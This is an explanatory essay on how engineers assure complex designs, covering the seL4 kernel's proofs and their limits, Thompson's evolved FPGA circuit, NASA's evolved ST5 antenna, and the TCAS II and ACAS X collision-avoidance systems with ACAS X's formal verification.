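In 2009 the proof still assumed that the C compiler, the hardware, about 600 lines of assembly code and about 1,200 lines of kernel startup code were correct. It also left out the details of managing the processor's caches, which hold copies of recently used data. Klein and colleagues assumed that cache operations had no effect on the memory that the C code accesses, and noted that this was true only if the kernel used those operations correctly.

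Direct memory access, which lets some devices write to memory without going through the processor, was another gap in the verification. A faulty driver could make such a device overwrite the kernel, so Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof*, the seL4 researchers' list of assumptions, says that engineers have to verify the drivers for these devices too. Many newer machines have hardware that restricts which memory each device can reach.

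By 2014 the team no longer had to trust the compiler. An automatic tool now proves that the machine code does what the C code means, so a compiler error that changed the kernel's behaviour would make this proof fail. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists this proof for 32-bit ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V processors. Without such a proof, engineers still have to trust the compiler. Version 14.2 of the widely used compiler GCC, for example, mistranslated code for one seL4 system call on RISC-V.

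Xavier Leroy instead proved a whole C compiler, CompCert, correct. Researchers could then compare a verified program with unverified programs that do the same job. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, which the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* quotes, describes tests with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. The researchers were looking for *wrong-code errors*, in which a compiler translates a program without complaint but the result does the wrong thing. As of early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler they had tested in which Csmith could not find any such errors, after about six years of processor time.

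### The record since 2009

The seL4 Foundation, which looks after the kernel, similarly reports that in more than 15 years of tests and use, nobody has found a place where the verified code departs from its specification. This is the developers' own count, and it covers only verified code. Even in the *verified configurations*, the combinations of processor and features for which a proof exists, people have found small defects in every kind of code or hardware behaviour that the proof assumes is correct.

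The table lists the main security flaws reported in the seL4 Foundation's release notes for three recent versions, *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024), *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) and *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026).

| Version with the fix | Flaw | Affected verified configurations? |
|---|---|---|
| 13.0.0, July 2024 | Crash when running virtual machines on several Arm processor cores | No |
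| 14.0.0, November 2025 | Crash from faulty records of virtual processors on x86 | No |
| 16.0.0, July 2026 | Crash during cache maintenance on 32-bit Arm | Yes |
| 16.0.0, July 2026 | A malicious virtual machine and its manager could run their own code inside the kernel on x86-64 | No |
| 16.0.0, July 2026 | One thread could overwrite a value in another thread's register on Arm | Yes |

The cache crash is the most instructive flaw. A program with the right capabilities could request cache maintenance on memory that was no longer mapped into its address space. The kernel did not check for this, so the operation caused a fault and crashed the whole system. The flaw was in every earlier version, and the seL4 Foundation rated it critical. Klein and colleagues had written in 2009 that the kernel could never crash as long as their assumptions held. The flaw broke their assumption about cache operations,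 which they had said depended on correct use, so the theorem remained true even though the system could crash.

Version 17.0.0 of seL4 followed an audit of unverified configurations and of code that the proofs don't cover. Anthropic reported some of the flaws fixed in that release, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*.

The proofs have grown to well over a million lines. In June 2026 Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification, finished the main correctness proof for the *mixed-criticality* version of the kernel on RISC-V. This version can limit each task's share of processor time, so that an Ethernet driver, for example, cannot delay a safety-critical control loop. Work on these proofs uncovered some of the errors fixed in version 16.0.0. In August, Proofcraft completed the proof of confidentiality for 64-bit Arm processors.

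The proofs cover only one processor core, although Proofcraft is extending them to a design that runs a separate copy of the kernel on each core. They also do not rule out *timing channels*, through which a program can learn a secret from how long something takes. Sison (2026) describes ongoing work to prove that seL4 can close these channels with hardware support. Engineers already use the kernel in autonomous aircraft and, since 2024, in electric cars from the Chinese manufacturer NIO.

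### Does the proof just copy the specification's bugs?

Klein and colleagues acknowledged that a cynic might say the proof shows only that the code has exactly the same bugs as the specification. They agreed that the proof cannot guarantee that the specification describes what users expect. But they argued that people can find mistakes more easily in the abstract specification, because it uses simpler concepts and is a third of the length of the C code when both are in Isabelle's notation. The proof also rules out whole classes of error, such as following a null pointer.

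The changes made during the first part of the proof partly support this reply. Writing two descriptions of the kernel and trying to prove that they agreed exposed many errors in the design, but the proof would not have caught an error that both descriptions shared. A specification can also require very little. The abstract scheduler always permits a switch to the idle thread, so a scheduler that never ran anything else would satisfy it. The priority rule is in the executable specification, so a user who cares about priorities has to read that too.

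The team also proved that the specification itself has properties that people want. Two of these are *integrity* (a program cannot change data without permission) and *confidentiality* (a program cannot read data without permission). Both are much closer to what a buyer of a secure system would ask for than a description of each system call. But Klein and colleagues accepted in 2014 that no formal proof can fully show that engineers built the right system, because "the right system" is not a formal concept. The developers therefore still test the verified code to see whether the specified behaviour is what they intended.

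The security theorems also have conditions. Integrity fails if whoever sets up the system gives two supposedly isolated programs permission to write to each other's memory. In some configurations, a verified program can set up the permissions from a written description, but someone still has to write that description correctly. Until Proofcraft changed the kernel and its proof in 2026, the confidentiality theorem held only if developers fixed each group of programs' processor time before compiling the kernel and left it unchanged while the system ran. This made the theorem hard to use in practice, because a system might need longer time slices while its virtual machines start up and shorter ones once it has to respond quickly to the outside world.

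## An evolved circuit and an evolved antenna: designs found by search alone

The seL4 team restricted how the parts of its kernel could affect one another so that people could reason about them. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997), Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex described a 1996 experiment that dropped such restrictions to see what a search would find without them.

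The hardware was a *field-programmable gate array*, a chip whose memory bits set what each small cell does and which neighbours it takes signals from. A computer can rewrite the bits at any time to turn the chip into a different circuit. Thompson used a corner of 10 × 10 cells. Each circuit took 1,800 bits to describe, so there were about 10⁵⁴² possible settings.

The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone and output a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock to time the waves or a few outside components to filter them, but Thompson allowed neither. One cycle of the faster tone lasts 0.1 milliseconds, and a signal passes through a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds. The cells therefore had to distinguish intervals at least 20,000 times longer than their own delays, which many people thought was impossible.

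### Five thousand generations

The search was a *genetic algorithm*, which imitates natural selection. It began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. A desktop computer loaded each string into the real chip, played ten half-second tones (five of each pitch, in random order) and measured the output voltage over each one. The score was

score = | k₁ × (average reading at 1 kHz) − k₂ × (average reading at 10 kHz) |

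Thompson set the constants k₁ and k₂, which are nearly equal, so that a circuit that merely copied its input to its output would score zero. Without this correction, small quirks of the measurement gave such circuits a high enough score that the search got stuck on them. An earlier scoring method, which recorded only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1, had also failed, because the search needed a score that rewarded very small improvements.

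The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The program bred the other 49 from parents that it chose by rank, often joining parts of two strings and changing a few bits at random.

| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| 0 | Always 5 volts |
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | Mostly high at 1 kHz, a copy of the input at 10 kHz |
| 1,400 | Mostly high at 1 kHz, mostly low at 10 kHz |
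| 2,800 | Low at 1 kHz, high at 10 kHz, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | Correct except for rare spikes |
| 4,100 | Correct |

The circuit's outputs for the two tones swapped between generations 1,400 and 2,800. This didn't affect the score, which doesn't depend on which tone gets the high voltage. Thompson ran the search to generation 5,000 and saw no further change. The whole run took two to three weeks, during which he worked on another project.

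### Disconnected cells that mattered

Thompson then had to work backwards to find which parts of the circuit contributed to its behaviour, as researchers now try to do with trained neural networks. He first traced every path that could lead to the output, which left about half of the cells and wires as candidates. Next, a program picked cells at random, held each one's output at 0 or 1, and left it fixed if the score did not fall. Some cells had so little influence that fixing any one of them made no measurable difference, but fixing them all did. For these, he watched the output on an oscilloscope for minutes at a time.

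The final circuit used only 32 cells. The test also showed that some cells mattered even though no path led from them to the output. Fixing the value of one of those in the top left corner caused stray pulses or a slight delay. Fixing the value of one at the bottom right badly damaged the circuit's performance, although no other cell used its value. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

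If an ordinary circuit diagram shows no wire between two parts, that means neither affects the other, which is the same kind of claim as a zero in Suh's matrix. Digital designers follow rules that keep this close enough to true. They also avoid uncontrolled feedback loops, so that each gate has time to settle at 0 or 1 before its inputs change. The search had no such rules, and the circuit it found was full of feedback. Its gates behaved as small groups of transistors that amplify voltages, which is what they physically are.

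Later tests showed that the circuit could respond to the length of a single pulse. While the input was high, all its feedback loops settled within about 20 nanoseconds and stayed still. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end, the output correctly showed whether the pulse had been long or short. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced this behavior. The researchers guessed that some stray capacitance slowly charged or discharged during the pulse, but they couldn't confirm it. They could better explain the disconnected cells, which lay on or beside the path of some signals whose timing was critical and seemed to alter their delays.

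The same tests did, however, show that every high half of the input wave reset the loops to the same state. This made it very unlikely that the circuit would work for hours and then change its behaviour, a fault that a search cannot detect when it gives each candidate five seconds. The researchers could reach this conclusion without knowing how the circuit measured time.

### A light bulb and an open window

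During the search the chip had stayed within 5 °C of about 31 °C, and over that range the circuit worked perfectly. Thompson then heated it to 43 °C with a 60-watt light bulb, and the output for the 10 kHz tone began dropping briefly to 0 volts. When he cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for the 1 kHz tone began jumping to 5 volts. The circuit's only time reference was the physical behaviour of its components, which changes with temperature. Thompson didn't think anyone could reasonably have expected the circuit to work outside the original range, since the score hadn't tested for that.

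He also loaded the final population into a different corner of the same chip. The previous best circuit scored about 7% lower there, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The original circuit also did worse on another chip of the same model. No two chips have exactly the same delays and capacitances, and a manufacturer's data sheet does not list the differences.

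Thompson proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that the score would include some of the missing requirements. He accepted that this might not work, because no set of trials could cover every combination of conditions.

### An antenna for three small satellites

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission flew three satellites, each about half a metre across, to test new technology and measure how solar activity affects the Earth's magnetosphere. The main requirements for the satellites' antennas fit in a small table. NASA hired a contractor to design the antennas by conventional methods, while a group led from NASA's Ames Research Center tried to evolve one. *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003) describes the group's work.

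| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Frequency | 8,470 MHz to transmit, 7,209.125 MHz to receive |
| Gain | At least 0 dBic in every direction between 40° and 80° from the vertical axis |
| Standing wave ratio | Below 1.2 at the transmit frequency, below 1.5 at the receive frequency |
| Size | Within a cylinder 15.24 cm high and 15.24 cm across |
| Mass | Less than 165 g |

Gain measures how strongly an antenna sends or receives in a given direction. An antenna with a gain of 0 dBic in one direction performs the same in that direction as an ideal antenna that radiates circularly polarised waves equally in all directions. The standing wave ratio shows how much of the signal reflects where the antenna meets its cable. A ratio of 1 means no reflection, and at 1.2 less than 1% of the power is reflected.

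The group decided in advance that the antenna would have four identical wire arms. One version of the search represented an arm as a small program of instructions such as "turn 30° about this axis" and "add 1 cm of wire". The computer ran the program to produce one arm and added three copies, spaced 90° apart. It then used a standard simulator, the Numerical Electromagnetics Code, to calculate how the antenna would perform.

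The program scored each design by multiplying three numbers, based on the standing wave ratio, shortfalls in gain, and the number of directions in which gain fell below the minimum. Lower scores were better. Because nobody can bend wire perfectly, the program simulated each design several times with small random changes to the joint angles and wire thickness, and kept the worst result. Thompson had proposed much the same protection for his circuit. SpaceNews reported that the first design took about 10 hours of computing.

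The antenna looked like a handful of unwound paper clips. "No human would build an antenna as crazy as this," Jason Lohn, the group's leader, said in a NASA feature. The group built it and measured it in an anechoic chamber, a room that absorbs radio reflections. The standing wave ratios were slightly above the limits, but Lohn and colleagues declared the antenna fully compliant. They blamed a mismatch in the test equipment and predicted that the antenna would pass once this was fixed. They may well be right, but the case for the antenna on this requirement rested on a prediction.

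The contractor's antenna shows that requirements can also be flexible. In a 2004 award entry, Lohn, Hornby and Linden wrote that it had failed to meet the mission requirements, while their own antenna had met them. But the mission's managers had also listed "desired" gains, which were higher at low angles above the horizon. They were willing to accept the contractor's antenna because it came closer to those gains.

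### A new orbit and a new antenna

While the evolved antenna was going through flight-qualification tests, NASA moved the mission to a much lower orbit. The antenna now also needed a gain of at least −5 dBic between 0° and 40° from the axis. The four-armed design could not provide this because its symmetry left a dead spot straight up, where it had not previously needed to send a signal.

Linden, Hornby and colleagues switched to a single arm without branches, which was also easier to make accurately, and changed the score. The satellites would spin about 40 times a minute, so the new score penalised gain that varied around the axis. It also set a separate target and weight for each angle. For most angles the target was 2 dBic, which left a margin over the required 0. A gain of 1.5 dBic received a penalty of 0.5, while a gain of −1 dBic received 5, because shortfalls below 0 counted three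 times as much. At the receive frequency, the program weighted the penalty by 1 at 60° from the axis and by 0.1 at 20°, where the requirement was looser.

Within a month the group had a new design and a prototype. Tests in an anechoic chamber at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center confirmed that it met the revised requirements. According to Tech Briefs, NASA approved it for the mission, and engineers installed flight-qualified copies on the spacecraft. The satellites launched on 22 March 2006, carrying what Linden and colleagues called the first computer-evolved hardware in space. On a mock-up of the spacecraft, two evolved antennas had reached 93% efficiency, compared with 38% for two of the contractor's antennas.

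### Why measurement was enough for the antenna

Nobody could say what each bend in the wire was for, just as Thompson could not say what each cell did. NASA could still accept the antenna because it knew the requirements and could measure whether the antenna met them. If an engineer checks the gain every 5°, the band between 40° and 80° contains 648 directions at each frequency. An antenna's gain usually changes gradually from one direction to another, so measurements at two nearby angles are good evidence about the angles between them. The spacecraft's body can add finer ripples, which is a good reason to measure on a mock-up. Sampling was not enough for Dijkstra's multiplier, because a correct answer for one pair of numbers was little evidence about the next.

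Engineers also had a theory that predicted the antenna's behaviour from its shape. They could simulate what would happen if a joint were slightly out of place, or if the antenna sat on a metal surface the size of the satellite. They could predict how the antenna would perform without an explanation of why its shape was better than others. They could not have made such predictions for Thompson's circuit. Its diagram left out the effects that made it work, and researchers' later simulation did not reproduce them.

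An engineer could still list requirements for the circuit, covering a range of temperatures, supply voltages and chips, and test samples against them, but it would be hard to know when the list was complete. Thompson could check temperature because he knew that it affects transistors. Nobody knew which physical effect the circuit used to measure time, so nobody could say what else, such as ageing or activity elsewhere on the chip, might disturb that effect.

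The antenna's list of requirements was complete for only one orbit, and the first design stopped being acceptable when the orbit changed. This did no harm because the engineers knew about the change and wrote a new requirement. A bad antenna would not have killed anyone, though NASA could have lost data from a three-month technology test.

### Wireless chips that their designers cannot explain

Machine learning now produces designs of this kind for commercial technology. On 30 December 2024, engineers led by Kaushik Sengupta of Princeton University published a description of wireless chips that a deep-learning system had designed. The chips combine ordinary circuits with electromagnetic structures such as antennas, resonators and signal splitters. According to Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'*, the system did in hours what would have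 taken people weeks, and it treated each chip as a whole instead of a collection of parts. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," Sengupta said in comments printed by The Engineer.

Much as NASA's group had, the team validated its designs by making them. Fudzilla reports that the team manufactured the chips, and Live Science reports that the chips proved more efficient than existing designs. The electromagnetic parts also resemble the antenna in that physicists have a well-tested theory of how such shapes behave, even when nobody can explain a particular layout.

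Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025) announced a $10 million project, led by Sengupta, to automate more of this work. The announcement lists self-driving cars and health care among the uses for such chips. Besides the efficiency of a sample chip, a car maker would need measurements from many chips, over the full range of temperatures in which people drive.

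## TCAS II and ACAS X: aircraft collision avoidance designed both ways

Unlike NASA's two antennas, airliners' collision-avoidance systems have to keep people alive. Engineers have designed these systems both ways too. The older system, TCAS II (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), follows rules that people wrote by hand. Its successor, ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), looks up its advice in a table of numbers that a computer calculated by optimisation.

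Both systems are a last resort. Air traffic controllers normally keep aircraft three to five miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. If that fails, the system on board warns the pilots in two stages, and *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) describes both. A *traffic advisory* comes 20 to 48 seconds before a predicted collision. A voice calls "traffic, traffic" so that the pilots look for the other aircraft. A *resolution advisory* comes 15 to 35 seconds before the predicted collision and gives an instruction, such as "climb, climb", while a display shows how fast to climb. The pilots fly the manoeuvre themselves. TCAS gives only vertical instructions because it cannot measure the direction of the other aircraft accurately enough to choose between left and right.

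An advisory that comes too late cannot prevent a collision, but unnecessary advisories distract pilots, disrupt traffic and, over time, lead pilots to distrust the system. The designers of both systems therefore had to decide how many unnecessary advisories to accept in exchange for safety.

### Choosing an advisory by rules

TCAS sends a radio query to the transponders of nearby aircraft once a second. The delay before each reply gives the distance, and the reply normally contains the other aircraft's altitude. TCAS projects both flight paths forward in straight lines. If the paths come too close together too soon, it picks a resolution advisory in two steps.

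TCAS first selects the *sense* of its advisory, up or down. It projects a standard climb and a standard descent, and selects whichever gives more vertical separation when the aircraft are closest. Each projection assumes that the pilot starts to respond after five seconds, then accelerates at a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity until the aircraft reaches a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute.

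TCAS then chooses the advisory's *strength* by picking the smallest change in vertical speed that gives the required separation. In an example from Kuchar and Drumm, an aircraft is descending at 1,000 feet per minute and has to pass at least 400 feet above another. Slowing the descent to 500 feet per minute is enough, so TCAS advises that. It would advise "don't descend" if the other aircraft were 100 feet higher, and "climb" if it were 200 feet higher.

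When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that one crew climbs and the other descends. If both units select the same direction at the same moment, the one with the higher transponder address reverses its selection. Many more rules cover special cases, such as one that stops TCAS from giving resolution advisories within 1,000 feet of the ground, partly to avoid conflicts with terrain.

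### Tracing a rule back to its purpose

Nancy Leveson and her students helped the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) specify the TCAS requirements in a formal language that reviewers could learn to read within minutes. The FAA adopted the resulting specification as the official version. It was about 400 pages long, according to *TCAS specification*, a set of University of Washington lecture slides. Leveson later used TCAS II as an example of an intent specification, the means-ends format she presented in *Intent Specifications* (2000).

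The format has seven levels. Level 0 holds the management plans. Level 1 states the system's purpose, including its goals, hazards, constraints and assumptions. Level 2 explains the design principles, and level 3 defines precisely how each component behaves. Levels 4 and 5 hold the detailed design and the code, and level 6 covers operation, including manuals, audits and error reports. Engineers follow links down the levels to see how something is done and up to see why.

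The rule of choosing the weakest sufficient advisory is an example. The table starts with entries from *Integrating Safety into System Engineering* and ends with the rule that Kuchar and Drumm describe, which satisfies the constraint.

| Level | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1: goal | Detect potential mid-air collisions in all weather and throughout navigable airspace |
| 1: hazard | TCAS interferes with a safety-related instruction from air traffic control |
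| 1: safety constraint | Advisories must require as little deviation as possible from what controllers have cleared the aircraft to do |
| 2: design principle | Use the weakest advisory that gives enough separation |
| 3: logic rule | Project each advisory and select the smallest change in vertical speed that meets the minimum |

TCAS doesn't always order the fastest possible climb, even though that would give more separation, because a fast climb could take the aircraft well outside the altitude the controller had assigned, and perhaps towards a third aircraft. The links upward from the rule record this reason. Without them, someone might change the rule to increase separation and bring back the hazard.

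The specification also records where its numbers came from. TCAS has to protect aircraft that approach each other at up to 1,200 knots horizontally and 10,000 feet per minute vertically, because the engineers assumed a commercial aircraft flies at no more than 600 knots and climbs or descends at no more than 5,000 feet per minute. It also has to work with up to 24 aircraft within five nautical miles. The engineers thought traffic might reach this density by 1990 and would not exceed it for 20 years, and recording those dates shows later engineers when to check the figure. Leveson warns that, without such notes, numbers become "gospel" and everyone is afraid to change them.

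### The reversal that never came

Another assumption in the specification is that the other aircraft will not make an abrupt manoeuvre that defeats the escape. On the night of 1 July 2002, a DHL cargo jet and a Russian passenger jet, both carrying TCAS, collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing all 71 people on board.

Errors at the air traffic control centre had let the two jets come too close at 36,000 feet. Forty-three seconds before the collision, the controller told the Russian crew to descend. Before he had finished speaking, TCAS issued an advisory for the same crew to climb and another for the DHL crew to descend. The DHL pilots followed TCAS and the Russian pilots followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. TCAS strengthened both advisories but never reversed them. Reversing them would probably have prevented the collision, because the Russian crew was already descending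 and the DHL crew was following its advisories.

Version 7 of the logic, which was then in use, allowed a reversal only under four conditions:

1. The aircraft with the lower transponder address has to start it.
2. The current advisory must lead to too little separation.
3. The reversed advisory must lead to enough.
4. The aircraft must be at least 100 feet apart vertically.

The Russian jet had the lower address. Its TCAS tested condition 2 by projecting the climb it had ordered, although the crew was descending. Until the last few seconds, the projected climb gave enough separation, so the test did not call for a reversal. If the lower address had belonged to the DHL jet, it would have met the first three conditions but not the fourth, because the two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically throughout. The designers had good reason to add that condition, which was meant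 to prevent reversals just as two aircraft cross in altitude, but they had not considered two aircraft descending together.

Researchers then found ten events in Europe, including Überlingen, in which one crew flew against its advisory, no reversal came in time, and the aircraft collided or nearly did. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, estimated that such situations arose more than 50 times a year in Europe and might cause a collision every four years. It proposed two changes. TCAS would check whether its own aircraft was following the advisory and, if not, would base its projection on the aircraft's actual vertical speed. TCAS would also drop the 100-foot condition in these vertical chases. With these changes, either jet could have started a reversal at Überlingen.

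MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tested the proposal by simulating encounters in which one of two TCAS crews ignores its advisory. Among the encounters where the change made a difference, it increased vertical separation in 92%, prevented a near collision in 22% and caused one in 2%. Version 7.1 of TCAS II includes the new reversal logic. Procedures now also require pilots to put a resolution advisory ahead of a controller's instruction, and require controllers to stop giving separation instructions to an aircraft once they know it is following an advisory.

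The assumption that pilots would obey promptly was wrong much more often than this one accident suggests. Lincoln Laboratory monitored flights around Boston for eight months in 2005 and 2006. Pilots responded to only 13% of "climb" advisories as quickly and strongly as TCAS's designers had assumed. In 63% they moved in the right direction but more slowly or weakly, and in 24% they went the wrong way. Some of them had probably seen the other aircraft and decided they could ignore the advisory. In Lincoln Laboratory's simulations of European airspace, TCAS cut the risk of collision about fiftyfold when both crews obeyed, but only about fourfold when one did not respond.

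*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) also reports that TCAS has so many interacting rules that a small change to one can alter collision risk and alert rates in ways that are hard to predict. In Suh's terms the design is coupled, and engineers have to simulate the whole system again after every change. Traffic had also grown, and unnecessary alerts had become common in busy airspace. Around 2010 the FAA began to support a system whose logic would be generated differently.

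### Calculating the advice backwards

The designers of ACAS X described an encounter as a *Markov decision process*, a model of repeated choices in which the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state and the chosen action. Such a model has four parts. For the version that gives vertical advice, they are:

- **States:** the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally.
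- **Actions:** each available advisory, or no advisory.
- **Transition probabilities:** the chance of each next state. The model gives the other aircraft random vertical accelerations and the pilot a random delay before responding.
- **Costs:** a very large cost for a near collision, and small costs for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

A *near mid-air collision* means that two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The computer looks for the action with the lowest expected total cost in every state. It does so by *dynamic programming*, which starts at the moment of closest approach, where the costs are known, and works backwards. If J_k(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s with k steps left, then

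J_k(s) = min over a of [ c(a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J_{k−1}(s′) ]

where c(a) is the cost of action a and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that it leads to state s′. The sum runs over all possible next states.

A toy version uses only the vertical gap between the aircraft, which can be 0, 100, 200 or 300 feet. The penalty is 1,000 for a gap of 0 at the end and 10 for each alert. If the system waits, the gap shrinks by 100 feet with probability 1/4, stays the same with probability 1/2, and grows by 100 feet with probability 1/4. (From 0, it stays the same or grows by 100 feet, with probability 1/2 each.) If the system alerts, the gap grows by 100 feet with probability 3/4, but stays the same with probability 1/4 because the pilot may be slow.

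| Gap | One step left: wait | One step left: alert | Two steps left: wait | Two steps left: alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ft | 500 | 260 | 135 | 82.5 |
| 100 ft | 250 | 10 | 70 | 12.5 |
| 200 ft | 0 | 10 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 300 ft | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

With one step left and a gap of 100 feet, waiting has a 1/4 chance of a near collision, so it costs 250. An alert costs only 10, because the gap can no longer shrink. The computer keeps the cheaper figure for each gap and uses it in the next calculation. With two steps left and a gap of 100 feet, waiting costs

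1/4 × 260 + 1/2 × 10 + 1/4 × 0 = 70

while alerting costs

10 + 3/4 × 0 + 1/4 × 10 = 12.5

so the system alerts. At 200 feet it waits, because it can still alert at the next step if the gap shrinks. Nobody wrote a rule telling it to hold back while there was time. The policy follows from the probabilities and costs.

The full calculation produces similar behaviour. Katz and colleagues explain that when two aircraft are flying level at almost the same altitude and still have time, it can be best to wait until it is clear which will end up higher. In the last moments before some collisions, the calculated policy gives no advisory because neither climbing nor descending would help.

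In flight, sensors never measure the state exactly, so ACAS X averages the cost of each action over the states the aircraft might be in. Suppose the gap in the toy example is equally likely to be 100 or 200 feet with two steps left. The average cost is then 36.25 for waiting and 11.25 for alerting, so the system alerts, although it would wait if the gap were certain to be 200 feet.

ACAS X also addresses the weakness that Überlingen exposed. The 33 advisory states in its table represent both the current advisory and whether the pilot seems to be following it.

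### The judgement behind the numbers

Dynamic programming finds the best policy for a given model and set of costs, but people choose both. If the cost of an alert in the toy example is 200 instead of 10, the system no longer alerts at 100 feet with two steps left, because waiting has a lower total cost (212.5) than alerting (250). The chance of a near collision from that position rises from zero to 1 in 16. The arithmetic is correct with either alert cost, so the right cost can't be determined from the arithmetic alone.

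The ACAS X team spent 15 months alternating between simulations and adjustments, some made by hand and some by automatic optimisation. It had to find a balance that the FAA, European air traffic researchers, manufacturers and pilots' associations would accept. People also decided which variables to include in the state and how finely to divide them. A variable left out of the state cannot affect the advice. Combining all the horizontal information into one number, the time to horizontal conflict, kept the calculation manageable but made the advice depend on a good estimate of that time.

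ACAS X still uses some hand-written logic. It adds further penalties during flight, for example to discourage "descend" advisories near the ground or to rule out an advisory that would send both aircraft the same way. If several aircraft are nearby, it works out how bad each possible advisory would be for the worst-affected pair and chooses the least bad one.

Engineers can give reasons for a cost or a probability in ACAS X, much as they could for a TCAS rule, but they usually cannot give a separate reason for one entry in the table, because each entry depends on everything that might happen afterwards. Manufacturers benefit because they can load a new table instead of translating complicated rules into code. Researchers have also compressed the table into neural networks, which bring their own verification problems.

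### Checking the table against the laws of motion

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, including André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon University, found a way to check the table without relying on the model that produced it (*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, 2015). They worked closely with the ACAS X developers. For each advisory, they used the equations of motion to find a *safe region*, the set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows that advisory cannot have a near collision.

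Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude, straight towards each other, and one pilot immediately obeys an instruction to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. At an acceleration of g/4, reaching that speed takes about three seconds. After that, the height gained in t seconds is about

25t − 39 feet

The aircraft has to be more than 100 feet higher before the two come within 500 feet horizontally. Gaining that height takes about 5.6 seconds. If they are approaching at 1,000 feet per second, the advisory is safe when they start more than about 6,050 feet apart. A pilot who climbs faster than instructed will be even higher, so the same boundary works for every permitted response.

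The group proved the general result with the theorem prover KeYmaera. The theorem has the form of a Hoare triple, except that the "program" includes the continuous movement of the aircraft. If the encounter starts inside the safe region, and every new advisory is safe when ACAS X issues it, no near collision follows. They wrote each region in two ways and proved the two versions equivalent. The first requires the aircraft to be far enough apart at every future moment, which suits the proof. The second is a set of formulas for the region's edges, which a computer can check quickly.

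The theorem assumes that ACAS X has perfect position and speed data, that neither aircraft turns, and that the other aircraft keeps a constant vertical speed. It also assumes that the pilot obeys within a set time. It is pessimistic in one respect, because it allows for the pilot accelerating up or down at up to g/3 during the delay.

The researchers then compared the safe regions with a version of the table called run 13, checking its advice for all 648,591,384,375 combinations of grid values. They counted a combination as a counterexample only if the table's advice was outside its safe region and some other advisory would have been inside. With a three-second pilot delay, about 15 billion combinations (2.3%) were counterexamples. The other 97.7% were either provably safe or *unresolvable*, meaning that no available advisory passed the test. Unresolvable states include those where two aircraft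 are already too close to avoid each other, so the 97.7% doesn't measure how much of the table is safe. The 2.3% isn't the chance of bad advice in flight either, because the count weights rare and common situations equally.

Jeannin and colleagues described four counterexamples in detail.

| Situation | Table's advice | What could happen |
|---|---|---|
| One aircraft is climbing and the other descending, each at 3,000 ft/min, and they are about to cross in altitude | Do not climb | The climbing aircraft levels off in the other's path, and a near collision follows about 20 seconds later |
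| Two climbing aircraft are 650 ft apart and approaching slowly | Do not climb | The pilot climbs harder for three seconds before obeying, and ends up too close to the other aircraft |
| The other aircraft is 150 ft away horizontally and 1,000 ft above, descending at 3,000 ft/min | No advisory | The pilot climbs for one second, after which even an instruction to descend comes too late |
| The aircraft are approaching at 2,350 ft per second, and one is climbing at 10,000 ft/min | No advisory | The pilot has no time to respond to a later advisory |

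The advice to the aircraft crossing in altitude is the most serious of these faults, because a pilot who followed it would have been safer without it. The developers traced this fault mainly to poor estimates of the time to horizontal conflict and began improving those estimates. The slow approach becomes dangerous only if the pilot reacts in almost the worst possible way. The fastest encounter is outside the limits that the TCAS engineers considered realistic, with a closing speed of about 1,390 knots and a climb rate twice their maximum for a commercial aircraft.

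The 2015 comparison also assessed each advisory as if the pilot would have to follow it forever, although ACAS X can issue a new one every second. In tests, the full system resolved many of the counterexamples by changing its advice later. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) therefore defined *safeable* regions, where an advisory need not be safe on its own if a later one can still correct it. Using these regions, the paper found between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations.

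In one of these, the first advisory is a mistake that cannot be corrected. An aircraft is descending at 2,000 feet per minute, and a second aircraft 300 feet above it is descending faster. The table's advisory is to keep descending. ACAS X cannot later order a descent faster than 2,500 feet per minute, which is too slow to escape, and by then it is also too late to climb. An initial advisory to climb would have avoided the near collision.

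Jeannin and colleagues gave such cases to the developers as stress tests. The developers had already found one of the faulty "do not climb" advisories through simulation and were correcting it, so proof was not the only way to find these problems. But the proofs made it possible to check every grid value in the table, whereas simulating every possible future from each value would have been impossible.

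Even so, Jeannin and colleagues called their comparison a thorough test rather than a verification of the table. Real aircraft are nearly always between grid points, where ACAS X interpolates the costs from the surrounding points. An advisory can have the lowest interpolated cost there even if it is not the best choice at any surrounding point. The comparison also left out the costs that ACAS X adds during flight, which can change the final advisory.

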